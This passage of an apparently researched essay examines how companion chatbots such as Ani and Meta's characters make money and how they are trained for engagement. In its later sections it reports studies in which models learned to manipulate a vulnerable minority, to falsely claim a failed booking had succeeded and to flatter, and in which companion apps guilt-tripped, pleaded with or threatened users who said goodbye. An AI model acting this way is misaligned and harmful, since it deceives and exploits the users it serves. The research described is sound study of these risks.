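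SpaceX's AI business, which includes Grok, X and data centres, earned $7.6 billion in the same quarter. Most of that came from renting computing capacity to other AI developers, including Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026). The same business earned $813 million a year earlier, according to *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3* (Gulf News).

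The figures for 2025 better reflect the company that launched Ani. That year the AI business, which includes the companions, had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. X's advertising sales were $1.8 billion, according to Social Media Today, which took its figures from SpaceX's filing. Advertising therefore brought in more than half of the AI business's revenue. In the same filing, SpaceX said it would raise X's revenue partly by "increasing engagement across our users".

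### What Meta takes from a chat

On 1 October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts, reels and advertisements they see. The change took effect on 16 December. Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking and is then shown hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for boots. Meta described such a chat as one more signal, like liking a page about hiking.

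The policy covers both typed and spoken chats. Meta's announcement mentions Meta AI and "our other AI features" but not the characters. However, Facebook's revised privacy policy applies to all the generative AI features in Meta's products, which would include them. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) compares the old and new versions for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. The new version covers what users type, the replies they receive, the actions they ask for and any feedback they give. It also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. If a woman tells a character that her brother is getting married, the policy allows Meta to record that about him.

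Meta said that it doesn't show people ads based on conversations with Meta AI about these subjects:

- religious views and philosophical beliefs
- political views and trade union membership
- sexual orientation
- health
- racial or ethnic origin

This list leaves out much of what people tell a companion, such as loneliness, a divorce, money trouble or a quarrel with a parent, though Meta might count some of these as health. Meta's promise also covers only ads, so it leaves open whether a conversation about an illness can affect which posts someone sees. And conversations mix subjects. If someone tells a character about both her drinking and her plans for a new kitchen, which an advertiser would pay to know about, Meta's software would have to separate the two subjects.

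Users can't opt out of having their Meta AI chats used to personalise ads, although they can use Meta's Ads Preferences to see fewer ads on a given topic or block an advertiser. *Your Meta AI Chats Will Soon Influence the Ads You See* (2025) concludes that the only way to prevent this is not to use the AI. It adds that Meta would not use conversations from before 16 December. WhatsApp is a partial exception because Meta won't use chats with Meta AI there to personalise Facebook or Instagram unless users have linked their WhatsApp account to their other Meta accounts.

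Meta said the change would apply in "most regions" and that it hoped to extend it everywhere. It didn't list the exceptions.

In Fortune's report on the announcement (Roytburg, 2025), an expert predicted that Meta would next design bots that keep people talking. That prediction would make sense if longer chats were worth more to Meta, which isn't obvious when the ads appear outside the chats.

### Are there advertisements in the chats themselves?

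The revised Facebook policy allows Meta to personalise ads in its AI features as well as in the feed. No outlet seems to have reported such ads in conversations with Meta's characters, so Meta may plan to introduce them later.

Musk has been more open about wanting ads. In August 2025, a few weeks after Ani's launch, he told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, Fortune (2025) reported. He said xAI had concentrated on making Grok clever and would now turn to "how do we pay for those expensive GPUs", the chips that run the model. It is unclear whether xAI ever sold such placements in the app. SpaceX said in its filing that it did not currently sell ads on the Grok API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Social Media Today thought the word "currently" left room for ads later. But people talk to Ani in the Grok app, not through the API,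 so the statement doesn't settle whether ads could appear there.

ChatGPT is the best available example of how ads in a chatbot work. OpenAI shows ads to users on its Free and Go plans but not on its more expensive ones. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026), OpenAI chooses ads based on the current topic and the user's rough location and device type. It uses past conversations only if the user agrees. OpenAI labels the ads, keeps them visually separate from the replies, and tells users that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Advertisers receive total views and clicks but can't see chats.

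Musk's proposal sounds different because advertisers would pay for a place in Grok's suggestions, making the ad part of the answer. In The Conversation's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026), marketing researchers warn that sponsored conversations could affect trust and the answers people get. The risk seems greater with a companion, because a user will find it harder to discount a recommendation from a character that has asked about their day for three months than to discount a banner beside a reply.

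### How Muse is supposed to pay

Meta charges differently for Muse, its agent for adults. Users can give Muse a name, a picture and a tone of voice, so it can easily become a companion persona. Asianet Newsable's *META Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks* lists a free version and two paid ones, at $20 and $100 a month, for people who need more computing power. Meta expects most people to stay on the free version.

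Meta plans to earn money from Muse by charging businesses a fee when it arranges a purchase. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2026 that shopping was already the most common use of Muse and that people spent an average of $200 per purchase, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. He said Meta's existing apps bring in several hundred dollars a year from each American user, and he expected Muse to bring in more.

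If Meta charged businesses a hypothetical 3% fee, it would earn $6 on an average purchase of $200. To earn $300 a year from one user, it would need that user to make 50 such purchases, spending $10,000. That is a lot for one user to spend, so either the fee will have to be higher or subscriptions will have to supply a good part of the money.

For now, Muse loses money. Zuckerberg called the agents "very compute intensive to run", but he expects them to become ten times more cost-efficient over the next year. More than 10 million people have set up an agent, and about a quarter of them use it on any given day.

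A fee on purchases gives Meta little reason to want long conversations. A user who chats for hours without buying anything uses more computing power than one who quickly buys a fridge, and earns Meta no fee. So Muse's willingness to talk about sex is hard to explain as a way to sell ads. It could still help Meta indirectly, since someone who is fond of an agent may keep it and let it do their shopping.

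A few weeks after launching Muse, Meta released Muse for Small Business, which helps companies find customers and draft advertising campaigns. Meta says it keeps what Muse learns about consumers separate from its advertising systems, but the business product is partly a way to sell more ads.

### Who pays for Grok?

At the end of March 2026, 1.9 million people paid for a SuperGrok plan and another 4.4 million paid for X Premium. Grok subscriptions in the United States started at $10 a month at the time, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. SuperGrok cost $30 when the companions launched.

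As a rough estimate, Grok subscriptions would bring in $228 million a year if all 1.9 million subscribers paid $10 a month, and $684 million if they all paid $30. The true figure could be a little higher than that if many have the top plan, SuperGrok Heavy, but it is probably well below the $1.8 billion that X earned from advertising in 2025. Only some of the subscription revenue can be due to the companions.

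Osmonbekov (2026), in *Top analyst*, calculated that the 1.9 million paying users were 1.6% of the 117 million people who used Grok each month. The equivalent share for ChatGPT in 2025 was roughly 5%. Some X Premium subscribers may also be paying partly for Grok, so 1.6% could be an underestimate, but the gap is large.

A survey by the research firm Recon Analytics gives a much smaller percentage because its denominator is people who use AI of any kind. The firm questioned more than 260,000 such American consumers and workers. In the second quarter of 2026, 0.174% of them said they paid for Grok and more than 6% said they paid for ChatGPT, IBTimes UK reported. If everyone answered in that quarter, 0.174% would be about 450 people.

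The year-earlier figure, 0.173%, dates from the spring of 2025, just before Ani appeared, so the survey allows a rough before-and-after comparison. But the survey covered only the United States, and the companions may have attracted subscribers who replaced others who left.

SpaceX's combined revenue from Grok and X subscriptions rose by $365 million in 2025 and by a further $177 million in the first quarter of 2026. X's advertising sales fell by $100 million in that quarter, which SpaceX blamed on an overhaul of its tools for advertisers. The rise in subscription revenue is compatible with the survey if it came from X Premium, other countries, people moving to more expensive plans, or growth in the number of Americans who use AI, since the same share of a larger group is more people. Any of these could explain the rise even if Ani sold few subscriptions.

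### A simple model

Advertising rewards a company for keeping people online, and a little algebra shows that subscriptions can too, although critics often say they don't.

Take one user over one month. Let *T* be the number of hours the user spends chatting, *a* the company's advertising income from each hour, and *c* the cost of running the chatbot for an hour. If the company shows ads during the chat, its profit from that user is:

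> (*a* − *c*)*T*

If it charges for the chat instead, let *F* be the monthly fee and *r*(*T*) the retention rate, meaning the share of subscribers who renew. The notation *r*(*T*) means that the rate may depend on how many hours people chat. The expected profit is then:

> *F* · *r*(*T*) − *cT*

In this invented example, an hour of chat earns 4 cents from advertising and costs 1 cent to serve, and a subscription costs $30 a month.

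| Hours of chat a month | Profit from advertising | Share who renew | Profit from subscription |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $0.30 | 80% | $23.90 |
| 20 | $0.60 | 85% | $25.30 |
| 40 | $1.20 | 85% | $25.10 |

Both companies would like the user to talk for longer. Going from 10 to 20 hours doubles the advertising profit. It raises the subscription profit by only 6%, but that is $1.40, more than four times the increase in advertising profit.

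When use rises from 20 to 40 hours, the advertising profit doubles again, but the subscription profit falls by 20 cents, because everyone who was going to renew has already decided to and the extra hours only cost money. In general, a subscription company gains from another hour only while *F* times the rise in retention is greater than *c*. With these numbers, an hour covers its cost if it persuades one more subscriber in 3,000 to renew. That is a very small increase, so the company would probably want more time from casual users and be indifferent only to extra time from people who already talk to their companion every evening.

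The formula also understates the value of retention because it counts only one renewal. Raising the renewal rate from 80% to 85% extends the average subscription from five months to nearly seven and increases what the average subscriber pays from $150 to $200.

The weakest assumption is that time causes retention. People who talk to Ani for hours may renew because they like Ani, and might have renewed after half as many hours. A company that understood this would try to improve the conversations, and might be happy with shorter ones. But a company can measure hours today and has to wait a month to see who renews, so it may well use time as a stand-in for retention even when it earns nothing from time directly. That would explain the points and streaks in Grok. Some companion apps that sell subscriptions also use guilt to delay users who say goodbye.

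Most of Grok's users don't pay. If 1.6% of users pay $30 a month and the rest pay nothing, the average user brings in 48 cents a month, which is much closer to the invented advertising company than to the invented subscription one. Time spent chatting matters here because free chats with the companions have a daily limit. Users have a reason to pay if they reach it in the middle of a long scene, but not if they exchange only five messages. Vineet Kumar of Purdue University, who studies products with free and paid versions, told Osmonbekov that a generous free version attracts more people, but one that is too generous gives them less reason to upgrade. Kyle Poyar, a former investor, told her that people who don't use Grok at least weekly will probably never pay for it. Talking to a companion every night is one way to form a habit of regular use.

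### When the chat pays somewhere else

Meta's policy since December 2025 fits neither formula, because Meta shows the ads in the feed and uses the chat to choose them. Let *D*(*T*) be the number of new interests that a user reveals in *T* hours of chat, and *v* the extra advertising income that each one brings elsewhere in Meta's apps. The profit from chatting is:

> *v* · *D*(*T*) − *cT*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new interest is worth 20 cents and an hour of chat still costs 1 cent. A user who reveals five interests in 10 hours earns the company a profit of 90 cents. In 20 hours the same user might reveal only six, since people repeat themselves, and the profit would rise to just $1.00. But if the character asked better questions and the user revealed eight interests in 10 hours, the profit would be $1.50.

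So this arrangement rewards disclosure much more than length, which favours a curious companion over a clingy one. An advertiser's ideal character would ask what the user is doing at the weekend, whether the flat has a garden and how old the dog is. An affectionate manner would help, because people tell more to someone who seems to care. But such questions can also be ordinary good manners. Mara, the invented girlfriend at the start of this subject, was instructed to ask them although no advertiser was involved, so a character's design alone wouldn't reveal the motive behind it.

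Meta's own rules exclude some subjects, including illness and religion, from use in advertising, so an hour of chat about them should earn it no advertising income. A companion that people mostly talk to about their health and beliefs would therefore be a poor investment. Meta also already knows a good deal from what people like, follow and watch, so a chat has advertising value only if it reveals an interest Meta didn't know about, or reveals one sooner than that activity would.

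Chatting can also take time away from the feed. If Meta earns $300 a year from an American who spends 30 hours a month in its apps (the hours are invented, and the $300 is at the low end of what Zuckerberg described), it earns about 83 cents an hour. An hour with a character that shows no ads earns nothing directly. If that hour replaces scrolling, Meta loses the 83 cents unless the user reveals something valuable. If it replaces television or sleep, or brings back someone who had stopped opening Instagram, Meta loses almost nothing and may gain. Meta therefore has a reason to want characters that bring people into the app, which was the purpose of its proactive messages, but less reason to keep people chatting.

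### How well does this fit the evidence?

Data from ChatGPT suggest that some hours of chat earn more from advertising than others, contrary to the formula's assumption. SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for tracking ChatGPT ads, put 50,006 commercial questions to ChatGPT in July 2026, and 12,974 of them, about 26%, produced an ad, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. The questions were chosen because someone asking them might want to buy something, yet about three-quarters earned nothing directly. OpenAI's rules also keep ads out of conversations about mental and personal health.

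Much companion chat would earn less than that. If a user spends an hour talking about a break-up, *a* could be close to zero, which would make *a* − *c* negative, and the company would lose money on every extra minute. An advertising company would then want the user to talk about something it can advertise, such as mattresses, or to go back to the feed. SE Ranking's data point slightly the other way. About 14% of the ads it saw were no closer in subject to the question than to a question picked at random, so some advertisers evidently pay to appear in chats unrelated to their product. If enough of them did, even aimless conversation would earn money, and the simple formula would work quite well.

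Meta's results are easier to reconcile with the formula for disclosure. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, credited AI with extra advertising revenue through "stronger engagement, better recommendations, and more efficient monetization". Only engagement is about time. Li also told investors that a new recommendation model had raised the rate at which people bought or signed up after seeing an ad by nearly 2% among the audiences it targeted on Facebook. That increase is small, but Meta's advertising revenue is very large. Meta hasn't said how much of the improvement came from chats, and they may have contributed very little because it has so much other data.

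xAI's behaviour fits the subscription formula in some ways, since streaks and the daily limit on free chats should both help to win or keep subscribers. Musk's "user active seconds" doesn't fit so well. A company that lived on Grok subscriptions would care more about renewals, and would worry about the cost of all those seconds.

Investors' expectations are a possible explanation. Keith Snyder, an analyst at the Center for Financial Research and Analysis, estimated that xAI accounted for 71% of SpaceX's value after the share sale, even though Grok had so few paying users. When a company's value depends on what investors expect from it years later, rising use can be worth more to it than the fees those users pay. This gives the company an incentive to increase use however it charges, and that incentive would have been strong at xAI in the year before the sale. There is no direct evidence that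 it influenced Ani.

Sexual content is another test of whether advertising shapes these personas. Advertisers usually dislike appearing beside it, while some users will pay for it, so we would expect a subscription company to allow it and an advertising company to forbid it. xAI and Meta both allowed it, but Meta did so in products where it doesn't seem to have shown ads, so it is only a weak exception.

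OpenAI's choices are harder to explain by how it earns money. It sells subscriptions as well as ads and could have limited erotica to its ad-free plans, but in March 2026 it dropped its plan to offer erotica to adults at all. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* attributed this to worried investors and the difficulty of keeping children out, since OpenAI's software for guessing users' ages was wrong more than 10% of the time. Tracey Follows, a futurist Axios interviewed, predicted that most of OpenAI's big competitors wouldn't be able to offer erotica either. Seven months later, Muse was offering it in text. Legal risk and the preferences of a few executives seem to have mattered at least as much as how each company charges.

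The companies differ in too many ways for any of these comparisons to isolate the effect of charging. ChatGPT could allow a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI offers the same product with and without ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. Researchers could use a similar method to send identical personal messages from free and paid accounts, using the same model, and count how often the reply ends with a question or an invitation to continue. If advertising encourages longer chats, replies to the free accounts should end this way more often.

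An hour of conversation with Ani can cost SpaceX more now than it did at Ani's launch. In 2025, a long conversation cost xAI little more than the electricity, as long as it had spare chips. Anthropic has since agreed to pay $15 billion a year to use SpaceX's data centres. If the same chips could serve Anthropic, a free user's hour with Ani costs SpaceX the rent it could have earned from them. A company that charges by subscription then has more reason to limit free chats than to prolong them.

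## Can a chatbot be optimised like a feed?

An incentive to hold people's attention matters only if a company can act on it. Social networks do so by ranking posts, and much of the method carries over to chat. Meta applied a version of it to its AI characters and published the results in March 2026. Its most successful update raised use per active user by 19.4%.

### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a social network, the software has far more posts available than it can show. For each post, a model predicts how likely this person is to respond in various ways, such as liking it or replying. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

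> score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *p*₁ is the predicted chance of one kind of response and *w*₁ is its weight, and so on for the others. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of response, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Suppose the choice is between a friend's holiday photograph and a stranger's angry post about politics. The weights and probabilities here are invented.

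| Response | Weight | Chance for the photograph | Chance for the angry post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Reply | 10 | 2% | 8% |
| Stay two minutes | 10 | 1% | 4% |
| Total score | | 0.60 | 1.25 |

The photograph is six times as likely to get a like, but the angry post ranks higher because the formula gives so much weight to replies and long stays. It also counts a furious reply the same as a friendly one. These weights favour angry posts even if nobody at the company wants them to. If the company cut the two larger weights from 10 to 2, the photograph would score 0.36 and the angry post 0.29.

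Some networks now optimise for behaviour beyond the next click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest, a site for collecting images, ranks posts partly by signs that they will lead to a deeper visit or a new use of the site. Retention rose in Pinterest's live tests.

### What Twitter's ranking did

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports the best test of what such a formula favours, an audit of Twitter with 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person first. For comparison, participants rated these and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed, mixed together in random order.

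The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary) overall and by 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents and left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

The researchers also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Participants rated the ranked selection slightly higher overall than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site. So time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted from political tweets, though not from tweets in general.

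Asking people what they want has problems too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by participants' stated preferences, anger fell. But the new ranking mostly removed tweets by the other side and attacks on the participants' own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common. A companion that did whatever its user said they wanted might likewise agree with them far too often.

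The audit covered about 20 tweets per person at one moment, so it can't show lasting effects. Its participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that ranking made no significant difference to political hostility over periods of up to three months.

### The same methods in a chat app

A company that offers companion personas can use measurements of its users' behaviour in several places:

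- It can rank characters as a feed ranks posts, by predicting the chance that this user will open a chat, send ten messages or return tomorrow. Meta was recommending some characters as "popular" in early 2025, which is a cruder version of this.
- It can give some users a system prompt that ends most replies with a question, give others one that doesn't, and keep whichever prompt leads to more use. Engineers call this an A/B test.
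- It can predict when someone is likely to open a notification and have the character write then. Meta could time its proactive messages this way.
- It can train the model on records of which replies people answered, liked or ignored.

Training changes a chatbot the most because it affects how the model writes in every conversation. It is also where chat differs most from a feed. A feed can only choose from existing posts, and there may be none that would keep a particular lonely man up past midnight. A chatbot can write him a message that would, using what he said last week about his divorce, and can reply when he tries to leave.

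The difference is a little smaller than it sounds, because people who post on a feed learn what the ranking rewards and write more of it. But they adapt slowly and for an audience, while a chatbot adapts in seconds for one person.

Chat is harder to optimise than a feed in one respect. Thousands of people may see the same post, so a network soon learns how people react to it. Usually only one person sees a chatbot's reply, and the company never finds out how that person would have reacted to a different reply. Companies therefore need a reward model to estimate that reaction.

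Chat is also harder for outsiders to audit. Milli and colleagues could compare Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological feed of posts from the same accounts, but a private conversation has no equivalent baseline.

### Training for longer conversations

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind on the companion app Chai. The chatbot used GPT-J, a small model by today's standards, which Chai had trained further on novels and other literature. For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, a reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. The chatbot itself did not change, so the reward model worked like a feed's ranking system, choosing among new replies instead of existing posts.

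Chai trained the reward model on its users' behaviour. One version predicted whether the user would carry on talking, and another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button to get a different one. A third predicted both. Chai tried each on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with a chatbot that had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention after 30 days |
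| --- | --- | --- |
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Other tests lengthened conversations by up to 70%. But in the table, the version that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back. A company that earns its money from renewals would do better to avoid disappointing replies than to prolong the chat. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar pattern in records of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, where users with the longest sessions came back less often. This was only a correlation, and those users may have run out of things to say. Chai's test was an experiment, although the company ran it on its own product and its paper still has an "X" in place of some results.

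The more recent *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ash, a mental health chatbot, was trained. The training uses a model that predicts 39 user behaviours, such as agreeing, complaining, gaining an insight or returning within a given number of days. The model then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results, which is the same formula that feeds use.

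Before trying this on real users, the team tested different weights on simulated users, starting from 1,500 real conversations. Rewarding replies only for making the user agree produced 95% of the gain in predicted retention that a mixture of 26 signals did, but it also made users write less, so the chatbot learned less about them. Rewarding longer messages from users led them to dwell on their troubles and express more distress, and made them slightly less likely to return.

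These results suggest that what a company is tempted to optimise its chatbot for depends on how it earns money. A company that sells subscriptions might be satisfied with a chatbot that agrees with users. If it instead wants users to reveal their interests to advertisers, it might reward the chatbot for drawing out long messages, but many of those could be about distress, which it can't use to sell anything. However, the results come from simulated users of a mental health service, and people who chat about other subjects, such as football, might write more cheerful messages.

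Another set of weights predicted even better retention, but it made users say much less, so the team kept the mixture. In a live test, the model trained with this mixture significantly improved retention.

### What Meta trained its characters to do

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta staff, describes 15 versions of the model behind the characters that people made with AI Studio. It defines the goal as improving "user engagement breadth and depth". This is better evidence of a usage goal than the leaked guidelines for proactive messages, because Meta published it.

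Breadth measures how regularly people in a test group used the characters over a week, and depth measures how much the active ones used them. The paper doesn't give the unit for depth, which could be messages or minutes. Between August 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight versions and tested each against its predecessor on randomly chosen users, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. Seven of the eight raised both breadth, by up to 8.8%, and depth, by up to 19.4%.

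The training worked roughly like this:

1. Meta collected conversations from real users and from its own testers, and filtered them for privacy and safety.
2. Trained annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. A reward model learned to predict their choices.
3. Other models learned from real users' behaviour. They predicted, for example, whether someone would write again within ten minutes or give a reply a thumbs-up.
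4. Meta retrained the chatbot on replies that scored well, and then used reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that its new replies earn higher scores.
5. It tested the new version on users, released it and began again with fresh conversations.

Meta trained its characters for engagement, but mostly through annotators' opinions of what was engaging. Predictions of real users' behaviour played a smaller part. Meta used only two, whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, to help choose training examples. It decided that both were unsuitable for reinforcement learning, partly because people often give a thumbs-up as they say goodbye, when flattery is common, so a model could learn to flatter. User behaviour therefore affects the characters' output less directly than it affects a feed, where predicted behaviour sets the order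 of items.

One version failed even though the reward model strongly favoured its replies. They contained far more emojis, and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta then decided that a new version should not beat the old one in more than 65% of the reward model's comparisons. This limit keeps the company from trusting a faulty prediction of engagement, but it doesn't limit engagement itself. Meta's main measures of replies included length, emojis, preachiness and mistaken refusals, none of which shows whether users were better off.

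Nie and colleagues also describe several layers of safety checks, including automatic rejection of unsafe prompts and replies. Yet during the same months, Wall Street Journal reporters found user-made characters that would play children in sexual scenarios. Meta's own characters, such as Big sis Billie, may have run on a different model.

Training for continued conversation could favour romance even if nobody asked for it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found, in logs from people whose chats had become delusional, that after a message of romantic interest from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. People may flirt more when they already have time for a long chat. But a reward model learns the pattern whatever its cause, and may give flirtatious replies a higher score. Meta noticed a related problem. Its users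 reacted so differently to romantic role play and other uses that a reward model could score a reply based on the type of chat instead of the reply's quality.

Meta has trained its general assistant partly on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of Meta AI's replies would get a heart, or "Love" reaction. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. They then trained the assistant using these predictions alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, giving the predictions a small weight raised the number of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The larger weight also made the assistant less helpful, as measured by Meta's reward model.

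When the team optimised too hard for hearts, the assistant began to close conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users tend to give hearts when a chat is ending, so the model had learned to say goodbye. Training a model to keep people talking would instead discourage goodbyes. The result depends heavily on the signal chosen, so optimising for user feedback won't necessarily produce a clingy chatbot.

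### What is known about xAI

The prompts, points and notifications for xAI's companions all encouraged people to keep talking, and xAI's staff labelled Grok's outputs for training. This evidence doesn't show whether xAI also trained Ani on how long people stayed.

A prompt may be enough to optimise a chatbot for engagement, and prompts are easier to discover than training. The Washington Post could find and quote xAI's prompts, but nobody reading a Meta character's prompt would have learned that annotators had spent months choosing its most engaging replies.

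### Learning to manipulate the few

Training on user feedback can also produce a chatbot that treats most people well and a few very badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to be safe, had it talk to simulated users, and repeatedly retrained it on which replies those users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

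In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model soon learned to give it. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward encouragement, and described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while still giving the other 98% sensible advice.

Suppose that, of 100 users, two give a thumbs-up only for encouragement and 98 only for good advice. A model that encourages everyone gets two thumbs-ups, and one that gives everyone good advice gets 98. A model that can tell the users apart can get all 100 by giving each user the kind of response they reward, so training pushes it towards doing that.

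The obvious remedies only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect on the therapist chatbot, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. In another setting, the chatbot had learned to tell users it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

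The experiment used only simulated users, whose weaknesses were unusually easy to spot, although the effect persisted when their descriptions no longer called them gullible. It shows how this can happen, but not how often it happens in products. A companion that remembers its users would have plenty of clues about which of them depend on it. Meta's A/B tests would be unlikely to reveal such a problem because they report averages, and a new version could harm one user in 50 and still raise the average.

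### When the user says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot, which gives it a chance to respond before they leave that a feed doesn't have. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages and then announce that it was leaving, 200 times with each app.

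Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional tactics to delay the user. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. In some replies the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon, and in others it pleaded, tempted the user with a secret or described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did this.

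The audit doesn't show that anybody designed these replies. Fiction is full of lovers who beg each other to stay, and a language model playing one may do the same without being instructed to. Chai, which had published its methods for prolonging conversations, had the lowest rate of such replies among the five, so training for longer conversations doesn't always lead a chatbot to plead with users who try to leave.

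The researchers tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a ready-made goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| It has one more thing to say before the user goes | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
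| It grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| It complains that the user didn't answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| It asks whether the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| It pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is close to the rise in messages. Time spent rose about sixfold, from 15 seconds to just over 90. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation.

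Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while the more forceful replies made people angry enough to answer back. People did not stay because they were enjoying the conversation. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and one suggested talking again after eight that evening.

These participants had no history with the chatbot, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone who needs to be somewhere might ignore the secret, and someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might find it much harder to leave. The experiment also doesn't show whether staying an extra minute makes a person more likely to return the next day.

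In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the plea and 74 after the grabbed arm. After "one more thing" it was 43, not significantly different from the neutral reply. The most effective tactic was the one people minded least. A company that ran A/B tests and tracked cancellations would probably drop the pleading and keep "one more thing".

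Later work suggests that companions do this over longer relationships too. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to continue, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly from people who had posted about their experiences online, so the interviews show that this can happen but are less useful for estimating how often.

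There is also evidence that companions are not unusually addictive. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

Developers can at least test for such tactics before release. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gives a second model a list of "engagement hooks" to look for in an assistant's replies. The list includes guilt about the user's absence, which Ani expressed to the Tom's Guide tester, but also "Come back anytime", which most people would consider polite. A test this strict suits an assistant better than a companion, whose users have asked for some warmth.

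The farewell study did not cover Meta's characters or Grok's. The five apps that delayed users when they said goodbye all sold premium features. Three of them, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, also carried ads. These three had the two highest rates of delaying users and the lowest rate among the five, so the study gives little support to the idea that advertising itself makes companions delay users. Flourish, which had neither ads nor premium features, never delayed users, but it was also the only one of the six apps built for wellbeing.

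## Does more time with a companion help or harm?

The objection to engagement targets depends on whether extra time with a companion does harm. Experiments show that a short chat usually makes people feel less lonely for a while. This benefit is hard to find over weeks and months, and there are signs that chatbots replace some contact with other people.

### The case for companions

Zuckerberg argued for AI friends in his April 2025 interview with Patel. He said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15. He thought physical company was better when available, but that many people can't get as much as they want. He added that people already used Meta AI to prepare for difficult conversations with a girlfriend or a boss, which might improve their human relationships.

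Zuckerberg also said that "people are smart" and know what is valuable in their lives. He argued that when an observer thinks a habit is bad but the person who has it finds it valuable, the observer is usually wrong. This is a serious argument, because people can easily disapprove of a widower's chatbot without offering him any company. Patel, who called himself "pretty libertarian" on the subject, still doubted that TikTok's users would say they were happy with how long they spent there. Zuckerberg replied that people have a good sense of what they want.

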